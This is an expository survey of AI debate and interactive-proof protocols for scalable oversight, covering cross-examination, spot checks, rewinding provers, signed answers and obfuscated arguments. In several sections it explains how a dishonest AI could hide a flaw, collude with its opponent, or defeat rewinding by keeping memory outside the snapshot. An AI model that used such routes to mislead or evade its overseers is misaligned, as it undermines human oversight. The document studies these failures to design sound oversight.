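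The theorem does not cover most functions. A plan with ℓ reads takes about ℓ·2^ℓ bits to write down, and there are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, so almost all of them need ℓ close to n. For nearly every function of 2^20 bits, the judge can save no more than a few dozen reads over reading the entire record. The judge can save more only when the question has some structure that the AIs can exploit, as the questions people ask usually do.

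### Circuit lower bounds, before and after November 2026

The general lower bound is just above log n, and raising it by a few bits for a single function in NP would until recently have been a breakthrough. A circuit with s gates gives a debate with log s + 3 reads, so any circuit for a function that needs at least log n + 6 reads must have at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared this 8n with the best bound they knew for an explicit function, about 5n, which Iwama and Morizumi proved in 2002.

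That record is for circuits without exclusive-or gates. Cross-examination works with any two-input gate, and the records for circuits that allow all such gates were lower. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives them as roughly 3.1n, by Li and Yang, and 3.5n, in a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam. A debate bound of log n + 5, which implies a bound of 4n gates, would have beaten both.

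None of these records still stands. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Part of the argument concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this part implies that the number of gates in a circuit for the problem must grow faster than the length of the list. OpenAI's Lean proof covered a different kind of network. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a Lean proof of the step to ordinary circuits with all two-input gates. For lists of N bits in total, these circuits need on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where η is an unspecified positive constant. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry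 and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits the circuit bound to Weis and extends it to certain encodings of satisfiability.

A debate bound of log n plus any constant implies only that a circuit needs a linear number of gates, so it would no longer set a record. A record would require the excess over log n to grow at least as fast as η·log log n. The old argument that log n + 6 must be very hard to prove is therefore much weaker, although such a proof would still give a new way to obtain circuit bounds.

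The new theorem doesn't raise any bound on DQC, because lower bounds on DQC imply lower bounds on circuits, but not the reverse. Element distinctness itself is easy to settle by debate. With 65,536 entries of 32 bits each, the AI that claims a repetition names two entries, and its opponent names a bit position where it says they differ. The judge reads 37 bits to identify the two entries and the position, then reads the bit at that position in each entry.

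### If Bob says nothing

In cross-examination, an honest Alice needs no help from Bob. However hostile he is, the judge checks three values and finds no error. But if Alice lies, the judge depends on Bob to point to a faulty gate. If he overlooks or conceals one faulty gate in ten, the judge will accept one false claim in ten, and reading the same pointer more carefully won't help.

A single AI can't do Bob's job for parity either. Suppose it can convince an overseer, who never rejects a true claim, that the parity of some record is 0. If one random bit of the record is then flipped and the AI answers as if nothing had happened, the overseer notices only if he reads the flipped bit. To catch the change two times out of three, he must read about 700,000 of the 2^20 bits. Adding a second AI that looks for the fault and reports it reduces the number of reads to 23.

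The theorems also assume that both AIs have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for parity, where either role takes at most a million additions. But in the PSPACE debate, an honest Alice may have to know the contents of the memory after 2^999 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether O(log n) reads are still enough for the judge when the debaters have limited computing power and may be unable to find a flaw.

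Finally, the judge must know which computation is in dispute. In a parity tree he can work out a gate's inputs from its number. In an irregular circuit with 2^20 gates he would have to look up two wires and the gate's type, which adds 46 bits that are not included in DQC. A simulation with random noise has no fixed correct run. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest AI could choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is very improbable, leaving its opponent no single step to attack. When a step is a human judgement, the judge has no truth table to check it against.

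### Who makes the debaters honest?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs with proper incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful. They worry most about the last condition.

DQC guarantees that one AI defends the true answer, because its rules assign one AI to each answer and one of the answers is true. Irving and colleagues don't assign sides, and they let both AIs defend the same answer so that neither has to lie. Their proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it doesn't hold and both AIs choose the same false answer, the judge sees no argument against it.

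Equal ability is the easiest condition to arrange. Irving and colleagues would train the AI against a copy of itself with the same weights. This prevents a liar from facing a less capable critic, but the two copies also share blind spots. The incentives come from the rule that only one side can win. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both AIs for seeming honest would let them collude on statements that are consistent but false. The competitive game might also go wrong in training. Once both AIs are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and then one of them can start lying again and win for a while.

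*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, contains the best available answer to the charge that debate presupposes honesty, though it isn't written as a rebuttal. In its protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy. If the claim is true, Alice wins by defending it honestly, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob almost certainly wins by following the rules, whatever Alice does. In an earlier protocol from the same line of research, Bob's winning strategy could depend on how Alice chose to lie, which makes it harder to learn. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in cross-examination, where a Bob who recomputes the circuit and names the first faulty gate beats every dishonest Alice.

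So the theory derives honesty from the wish to win. It can't guarantee that training produces AIs that want to win this particular game and play it well. The defenders are open about this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four things that a developer would have to demonstrate:

- Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the game.
- Near such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases.
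- Continued training keeps that error rate from drifting once the system is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Chen and colleagues are right that no theorem about debate establishes the first of these, and a judge who reads 23 bits cannot tell an error-free transcript from one that Bob chose not to challenge. But their alternative, a proof by a single AI, cannot replace debate in every case. Its main protocols save the overseer work when the output would stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers to his queries were wrong. Parity does not meet this condition if each look at the record counts as a query, because one wrong answer is enough to flip it.

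## What if correctness depends on human judgement?

In both debates and single-AI proofs, the overseer checks one small step himself. He can do that when the step is an addition or a logic gate. But he has to ask a lawyer whether a clause in a contract is fair, or run an experiment to see whether a molecule binds to a protein. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. The contract is correct only if every passage is correct, and whether a passage is correct is a matter of human judgement.

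### Judgement as an oracle

An oracle is a black box that answers judgement queries. The lawyer and the laboratory are both oracles, and a web search can be one too. Theorists treat each oracle as a fixed function O. In the definition Guan and colleagues use, an answer never depends on earlier questions, which is only roughly true of people.

The whole task then becomes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with some oracle gates, each of which represents one question. A question may depend on earlier answers. For instance, an unusual definition in one clause may lead to questions about every clause that uses the defined term.

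A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) believes an interactive proof "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. Nobody can write down the function that human judgement computes, and a relativizing result works without such a description. Another reason, according to Guan and colleagues, is that we don't know what abilities future AIs will have.

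### Where sum-check breaks

Sum-check runs into trouble only at its last step, where the overseer has to evaluate the function at a random point himself. With a formula, he can calculate the value. For a human judgement O(x, y) about two yes-or-no facts, he can obtain only the four values at x, y = 0 or 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches those values, and at the point (3, 2) it equals

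2·O(0, 0) − 4·O(0, 1) − 3·O(1, 0) + 6·O(1, 1).

All four answers affect the result, so he needs all four. If each question is 20 bits long, the value at a random point depends on the answers to all 2^20 possible questions, including those the computation never uses. He can't leave this calculation to the AI, because it is the only test that involves the oracle.

Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails when all parties share a random oracle. Debate avoids this problem because it narrows the dispute to a single gate, and the judge can ask the human that gate's question.

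### One false answer among thousands

No other protocol with a single AI can fully replace debate here. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that for a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses, some computations of t steps have no proof system in which the overseer asks only o(t) questions. He can always ask all t questions himself, so the AI can reduce the number he asks by at most a constant factor. The theorem holds for any number of rounds, even if the overseer errs up to a third of the time and the length of the messages and his running time grow as any polynomial in t.

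The proof resembles the argument that a single AI cannot check a record's parity for an overseer who reads only a little of the record. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and the AI claims that a lawyer would approve them all, but one random passage has a flaw and the AI behaves exactly as if it were fine. An overseer who never rejects a true claim can catch the lie only by asking the lawyer about that passage. To catch it two times out of three, he has to ask at least 6,667 questions.

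Cryptographic protocols such as Kilian's don't escape this bound, because the cheating AI does no more work than an honest one.

Barbara and colleagues also proved a bound for claims that something exists, such as a molecule that passes a series of tests. If it takes t bits to describe the molecule, the AI must send on the order of t bits, so it can't do much better than to name the molecule. There are only 2^o(t) messages of o(t) bits, and each can lead the overseer to test only polynomially many molecules. All possible messages together would therefore lead him to test a negligible share of the 2^t candidates.

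Human answers aren't random, and Barbara and colleagues point out that if an oracle is easy to predict, the overseer can learn a model of it and use ordinary proofs about the model. They leave open exactly which oracles make proofs with few queries impossible. But the contract example requires only that the flaw could be in any passage and that no model available to the overseer can predict where, so it applies even if the answers aren't random.

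### The spot-check rule

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers to its oracle questions are wrong. (If a wrong answer changes the later questions, an answer counts as right if it is right for the changed question.) Robustness rules out the attack on the contract, because the AI can no longer reach a false output by changing a single answer. The overseer can then proceed as follows:

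1. The AI lists an answer for every oracle gate.
2. The overseer checks that the claimed output follows from these answers. This is now an ordinary computation, with no oracle in it.
3. He picks k oracle gates at random, puts their questions to the human and rejects if any listed answer is wrong.

If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The probability that all k checks miss the wrong answers is then less than (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 1 per cent, 299 checks catch a false output with 95 per cent probability, and 1,375 checks reduce the chance of missing it to below one in a million. The number of checks needed is the same whether the computation involves ten thousand judgements or ten billion. Reducing the chance of missing a false output to δ takes about ln(1/δ)/ε checks.

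The rule leaves three problems. The AI must commit to its list before it learns which gates the overseer will pick. The overseer needs a way to do step 2 without redoing the computation. He also has to know that the listed questions are the ones that would actually arise in the computation.

### Three protocols for robust computations

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published protocols that solve all three problems. The simplest applies when every question follows directly from the input. The overseer uses an interactive proof of proximity to check, from a few entries, that the list is close to one that gives the claimed output. The AI sends those entries, and the overseer asks the human the corresponding questions. The overseer then uses Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's layered version of sum-check to confirm that they are the right questions, which works because no oracle gate comes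 before a question.

If questions depend on earlier answers, the gates form several levels, and the overseer has to check the questions at each level against the answers below it. A proof of proximity shows only that *some* list close to the correct one would lead to these questions. There may be many such lists, and the AI could switch between them after seeing what the overseer asks. To prevent this, the AI first sends a checksum for each level. Any two different lists close to the correct one have different checksums, so the AI can defend only one list per level. The overseer and the AI then work backwards through the levels, with one proof of proximity for each.

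The third protocol needs far fewer rounds but relies on cryptography. The AI commits to its list with a hash tree and uses Kilian's argument system to prove that the list gives the claimed output. The overseer then asks the AI to open 2/ε random entries, or 200 for ε = 1 per cent, and checks them with the human. The protocol misses a false output about 13 per cent of the time, and repeating it lowers that figure.

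### Rewinding the AI

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to keep the AI from changing its list without using hashes or checksums. An AI is a program, so an overseer who controls the machine it runs on can save its state and restore it later. In a rewindable proof, the AI computes its whole list of answers and the value of every gate, and encodes both with an error-correcting code, but sends nothing. The overseer then saves a snapshot. Whenever he wants to read a symbol of the encoded list, he restores the snapshot and asks for that symbol.

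The AI has no memory of the overseer's other questions, so its reply depends only on the snapshot and the current question. The replies are therefore like entries in a written proof.

In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson achieved a similar effect by questioning several provers who could not communicate with each other. Guan and colleagues show that a rewindable prover can prove the same claims as separate provers. But their method for replacing one rewindable AI with two separate ones divides the overseer's chance of catching a lie by the number of questions he asks.

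The table compares the protocols for a computation with an input of n bits, one bit of output, S gates, ℓ oracle gates and depth D. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the overhead of repeating a protocol to reduce the error.

| Protocol | Judgement queries | Overseer's computing time | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, questions fixed by the input | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | Any prover |
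| Chen and colleagues, d levels of questions | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | Any prover |
| Chen and colleagues, hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant | Provers with limited computing power |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | log S | Any prover that the overseer can rewind |

The first two protocols reduce the human judgement needed but may barely reduce the work of the overseer's computer. With a million oracle gates, a depth of 100 and ε = 1 per cent, the term εℓD is also a million. The overseer can run the protocol with ε = 0.01 per cent instead, since a computation that tolerates 1 per cent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01 per cent. That reduces the term to 10,000 but raises the number of human judgements from hundreds to tens of thousands.

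Rewinding avoids this trade-off. The overseer's computer must read the whole circuit once in advance, but it can reuse the result for every later input. For ε = 1 per cent, a single run samples 180 oracle gates and accepts a false output at most a third of the time. Thirteen runs require 2,340 judgements and bring the error below one in a million. The AI's work is proportional to the size of the computation, and no step depends on an unproved assumption. When Guan and colleagues replaced the hashes in Flock with rewinding, the prover ran about twice as fast.

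### An experiment with 67 million judgement gates

Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol with an image classifier in place of the human. The classifier receives six bright pixels from an image of a handwritten digit and predicts the digit. On random sets of six pixels, it is right 59.4 per cent of the time. Each circuit runs the classifier on many six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether it predicts a given digit for more than half of them. Guan and colleagues used 50 images and between 2^8 and 2^26 views per image, although a few images had too few different views for the largest circuits.

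The median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 at every size, with an error probability below 2^-40. At 2^26 (about 67 million) views, the overseer made 840,000 times fewer queries than the circuit.

The spot-check rule explains why the number hardly changed. The median circuit had a robustness of about 0.31, meaning that roughly 81 per cent of its views voted for the correct digit. At that robustness, 77 random checks are enough to reduce the chance of missing a false output to below 2^-41.

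The savings in computing time were much smaller, because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table. The overseer's program was faster than evaluating the circuit directly only above about seven million views, and at 2^26 (about 67 million) views it took an eighth of the time. The AI's side took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. If each query went to a person or a large model, the number of queries would matter far more than these computing times.

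The experiment shows that the protocol is practical, but not that this task requires it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer could estimate a simple majority from about as many random views without an AI. They also selected images for which the smallest circuit gave the right answer and had a robustness of at least 1/8. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more with the answers than count them, and neither is true of their circuits.

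### Memory outside the snapshot

The guarantee fails if the AI has any storage that the overseer doesn't restore. For example, if the AI can write to a file on another server, it can record every question there, read the record after each rewind and fit its next reply to the earlier ones. An AI agent that can send messages or edit a web page has such storage. The snapshot must also include any random numbers that the AI uses.

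If the AI can consult the same human expert as the overseer, and the expert remembers earlier questions, the expert's replies may give the AI information from before a rewind. The theorem excludes this by modeling the expert as an oracle that computes a fixed function, but in practice the overseer would have to ensure that the expert's answers don't depend on earlier questions. Guan and colleagues also count nothing for each rewind, although restoring a real model means copying its state.

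### Low-degree oracles and signed answers

If the oracle O is a polynomial of low degree and answers at any point, even one such as (3, 2, 4), Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query and no robustness. The AI constructs a polynomial G through its questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second and so on. It also constructs a polynomial F for the answers, with F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. It commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's argument system to prove that these answers lead to the claimed output. The overseer then picks a random u, has the AI reveal G(u) and F(u), queries the oracle at G(u), and checks that the answer equals F(u).

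If even one answer is wrong, F and O(G) are different polynomials, which can agree at only a small fraction of points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than 100 million points, out of 2^128 or more. The method could work for a database, such as a stored copy of the web, if a trusted party computes the values between its entries. But it can't work directly for human judgement, because a point such as (3, 2, 4) doesn't correspond to a question a person could answer. Chen and colleagues see the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn.

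*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) instead prevents the AI from changing any answers. The person, laboratory or server that acts as the oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and its answer. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The AI then gives a short proof that it has valid signatures for all the answers and that these answers lead to the claimed output. To cheat on the contract, the AI would need the lawyer's signature on an approval of the flawed passage.

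This works for every computation and needs only collision-resistant hash functions. The overseer must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. However, signatures don't reduce the amount of human judgement needed, because somebody has to sign every answer that the computation uses. With spot checks, the AI can predict the answers, and the human supplies only a few hundred. Signatures therefore suit laboratory tests and database lookups that take place anyway better.

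### When a check must reveal the evidence

Sometimes the overseer should not see the information that the AI's conclusion is based on. A drug company may want to convince a partner that a new molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure. An employer may need to know whether somebody is fit to work at heights but has no right to see their medical records. For ordinary computations, zero-knowledge proofs can show that a result is correct without revealing the private data behind it, and cryptographers have built such proofs even for the outputs of large language models.

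In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues proved that this is impossible for some computations with a random oracle, even if the overseer and the AI spend far longer on the check than the computation itself takes. They use a very weak notion of privacy, under which the overseer may learn a lot about the secret as long as he can't recover all of it or find another secret that would pass the same check.

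The proof uses a table of random bits with m columns and one row for each possible m-bit secret. In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a 0 means the molecule passes that test. The AI claims to know a row of zeros. A cheating AI can pick a random row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follow the honest strategy. About 37 per cent of these tables have no row of zeros, and in those cases the overseer should reject the AI's claim.

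But the cheating AI sends the same messages as an honest AI whose row contains only zeros. The overseer can tell the two cases apart only by looking up an entry in that row, which requires him to name the row. The row's name is the secret, so with a fair probability he also learns the secret when the AI is honest.

Adding a second AI to debate the first doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that its opponent and the overseer may still be able to recover it. Robustness reduces the number of queries, but a single query about a molecule can reveal its whole structure.

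Signed answers make zero-knowledge checks possible. The laboratory tests the molecule and signs the results, and the AI proves that it has the required signatures without showing them. This hides the secret from the partner, but not from the laboratory.

### Are real tasks robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on every single human answer doesn't mean much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

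Asking several people each question does not help with the contract, however. Suppose one bad passage out of 10,000 makes the contract unacceptable, and each question concerns only one passage. In a robust check, the questions about any one passage must make up more than a fraction ε of the total. Otherwise all the answers about that passage could change from "fine" to "bad" without affecting the output. The 10,000 shares can't add up to more than 1, so ε must be below 1/10,000, however many people answer each question. At that level, the spot-check rule requires about 30,000 judgements, three times as many as having a lawyer judge every passage once. Asking several people protects against their random mistakes, but not against an AI that concentrates its lies on a single passage.

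The same is true of a search for one forbidden contact or one breach in a company's record. The overseer can make such a task robust only by changing the question, as in the earlier example with a gap between 5 and 15 per cent.

Many proposals for oversight repeatedly break a hard question into smaller ones. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes such a computation as a tree with the human's answers at its leaves. Deeper trees are less robust. Suppose each question has three subquestions and takes their majority answer. At ten levels, there are 59,049 leaves, and 1,024 wrong answers in the right places can flip the result even if every leaf has the same correct answer. That is 1.7 per cent of the leaves, so about 170 spot checks catch a false result 95 per cent of the time. At twenty levels, wrong answers at 0.03 per cent of the leaves are enough, and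 the number of checks rises to about 10,000. This is still a tiny share of the 3.5 billion leaves, but each extra level increases the number of checks by half.

An honest AI also has to predict the human's answers well. If it gets one answer in a thousand wrong, a computation with ε = 1 per cent still gives the right output, but the AI fails at least one of 299 spot checks about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few failures helps here too. With 1,000 checks and up to four wrong answers allowed, the overseer accepts this AI's true claims more than 99 per cent of the time and false claims at most about 3 per cent of the time.

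Systematic mistakes are harder to handle, because the protocols treat whatever the human says as correct. If most people misjudge the same passages, asking more people won't help. A robust computation still gives the output that correct answers would have given if such mistakes affect at most a fraction ε of the answers. If they affect more, the overseer may accept a wrong conclusion from an AI that predicts human judgement perfectly. UK AISI notes that its safety case sketch for debate and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point.

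Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Their protocols also assume that the overseer has a description of the computation and only lacks the time to carry it out. If nobody knows how to break a task down into human judgements, the overseer has no circuit whose answers he could spot-check.

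## How many judgements does a debate need when the debaters cannot find every flaw?

A debate can begin before anyone has a full description of the computation. Alice breaks the question into sub-questions as she goes and writes out only the branch in dispute, so the full tree of sub-questions can be far too large to write down. But this also lets her choose how to divide the question. If she is lying, she can pick a division in which Bob knows that some part is false but can't tell which. The judge still reads very few bits, but not the ones that would reveal the false part.

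### A flaw that neither AI can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Suppose that x is the product of two large primes and that neither AI, Alice or Bob, can factor it. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor of x. Both AIs can learn from a quick primality test that she is wrong, but not which range contains the factor. If Bob could always name the right range, he could keep halving it until only the factor was left. For an x of 2,048 bits, that takes about 1,000 halvings, and because Bob has to guess each time, his chance of always being right is about 1 in 2^1000.

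A judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to cause trouble. But they also give a recipe that works for any false statement F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either AI can tell, and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, only the first claim is false. Alice can then split each claim. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both of these are true, and if A is false, exactly one is. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and Bob can only guess which.

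Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people about physics puzzles, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every puzzle they studied. Honest arguments were often just as long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. The work was exploratory, and they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

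They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the conclusion is false. The argument must either be short compared with the computation available or be so robust that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. For AIs limited to polynomial time, this reduces the questions debate can settle from those in PSPACE to those with written proofs that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of debate's requirements.

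### Writing the whole argument down

If Alice has to write out every step that a human might want to check, she can't hide a flaw in a part she never expands. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses this idea in a protocol that resembles cross-examination. Alice writes down all T steps of the computation, including her predictions of any human judgements it calls for. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it with at most one question to a human.

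The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest AI and the judge both do little work. The honest AI needs on the order of T log T steps, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. If Bob can predict human answers, he finds a false step by going through the list.

People disagree, so the paper also covers human answers that are partly random. Alice predicts a probability for each answer. She might say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the method of some study on caffeine and learning. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her prediction. Small errors in many predictions can add up, and a number K limits their combined effect. If no single answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final output changes by less than K points. The size of the sample depends on K.

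The number of human answers grows as K². If the output depends on the average of T answers, K can stay small however large T is. If it depends on their parity, K can be about T, and the protocol then saves nothing. The constants are also large. The published formula gives at least about 20 million answers when K is 1, so in this form the protocol is useful only for enormous computations.

The main obstacle, though, is the size of T. An AI may have learned shortcuts that produce the answer quickly but that no human can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay, points out that a version a human could check might be about as long as all the AI's training data. Suppose Alice needs 10,000 steps, and explaining each one to a human takes another 10,000. She would have to write 100 million steps. If she wrote her own 10,000 steps and expanded only the one that Bob disputed,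 she would write just 20,000. But then she could again make a false claim in one of the first 10,000 steps, and neither AI could tell which step was false.

### Bob gives probabilities

Even if Bob can't find the flaw, he can say how likely each part is to contain it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn this into a protocol, which they first published in 2025:

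1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is, which also gives a probability for each sub-claim.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim. In the last round, a human judges the claim that is left.

Alice's score in each round depends on how Bob's earlier probability for the current claim compares with the one that follows from his new estimates. She gains points if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses points if they differ in the other direction. The stakes rise by a constant factor, ρ, each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error earns more than she lost in the earlier rounds.

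Suppose that exactly one of q sub-claims is false and neither AI knows which. Bob estimates that each is false with probability 1/q. Alice has to pick one, and it will most likely be true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/q. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to 1/q². She therefore gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument, although Bob never finds the flaw.

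Bob can abuse the same freedom against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion follows only if 100 sub-claims are all true, and they are. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His estimate for every sub-claim is then 99 per cent, only one percentage point too low, yet together his estimates imply that her conclusion is certainly false. The protocol therefore guarantees a win only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can flip the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Alice's argument has ρ = 100.

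The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, fixed the proof, and are listed as co-authors on the corrected July 2026 paper.

### A guarantee on average

If Alice can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument, honesty earns her an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d. If she answers only a fraction c of all questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score to at most c/ρ^(d+1) plus a small term, which he can shrink by using more computing power. Lying therefore lowers her score, even when she uses unstable or obfuscated arguments. When training has nearly reached an equilibrium, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly, where ε measures how closely the conditions of the theorem hold.

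This is an average over the questions used in training. The score in a single debate is only loosely related to who was right, and the remaining wrong answers could all be about the same topic.

Bob's good strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers, so the proof shows only that a fairly small Bob exists. He is fairly small only when there are few sub-claims, because his size grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, and with 99 it has 90 digits.

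The AIs must also have similar knowledge. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving accepts that a much stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways that Bob can't defend against. Training may also fail for more ordinary reasons. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model in both roles and got degenerate strategies instead of truthful reasoning, although such a small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

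### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) gives a protocol that works for each question separately and doesn't require Bob to adapt to Alice. The protocol is based on fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few wrong sub-answers can flip a conclusion. For Alice's honest answers, this sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which her argument is ρ-stable.

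Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some subject support a certain assumption, with 66 in favour and 33 not. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the probability that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, slightly more than a quarter. For longer lists with two thirds in favour, this minimum probability approaches a quarter. The fractional block sensitivity is the reciprocal of that limit, ρ = 4.

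If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the majority. Bob's chance of picking the false paper falls to 1/50, and ρ rises to 50. If a conclusion requires all of q sub-claims to be true (a logical AND), ρ equals q. But if Alice says that the conclusion fails because of one particular sub-claim, Bob knows which one to check, and ρ is 1.

To define ρ in general, call a set of sub-answers sensitive if changing all of them changes the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that allows this. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him a probability of at least 1/ρ of picking a member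 of any given sensitive set.

Finding the best weights is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Its paired problem, called the dual, assigns weights to the sensitive sets instead. It makes their total weight as large as possible while keeping the combined weight of the sets that contain any one sub-claim to at most 1. Both programs give the same ρ. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) describes a closely related measure, the expected number of inputs that a randomized verifier must look up to confirm a function's value.

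Unequal weights can save a lot of checking. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires the same majority of 99 papers and also requires the company's own data to be genuine. A wrong answer about the data can flip the conclusion by itself, but uniform spot checks, like those in Chen and colleagues' protocols for a single AI, would pick that answer only one time in 100. Bob gives it a weight of 1, which raises ρ only from 3.9 to 4.9, and he picks it about one time in five.

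### One branch per debate

The two AIs agree in advance on the depth d, on a limit ρ for the sensitivity and on a rule for combining sub-answers, such as a majority vote. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and gives an answer to each. If these answers don't lead to her answer for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at those answers. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
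3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random according to his weights, and it becomes the current claim.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

If Alice's first answer is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^-d, whatever she does. In any round where her answer to the current claim is false, she must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly, because correct sub-answers would have led to the correct answer. Correcting exactly her wrong sub-answers would change the conclusion, so the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly is sensitive. Bob therefore picks one of its members with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer in the next round. This happens in all d rounds with probability at least ρ^-d, in which case the human sees a false answer at the end. If Alice breaks a rule along the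 way, she loses earlier.

Bob only needs to understand the structure of the argument well enough to compute the weights, and he can do this without knowing which sub-answer is false.

With q = 99 and d = 5, the full tree has 99^5 leaves, or about 9.5 billion. The table gives the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate under different limits on how fragile Alice's arguments may be.

| Most fragile argument allowed | Limit on ρ | Chance of catching a lie |
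|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 in favour | 2 | 1 in 32 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Majority, 55 of 99 in favour | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

With a limit of 4, about 3,070 debates catch a lie with 95 per cent probability. Each ends with one human judgement. Alice gives 495 sub-answers per debate, or about 1.5 million in total, which is still a tiny fraction of the tree.

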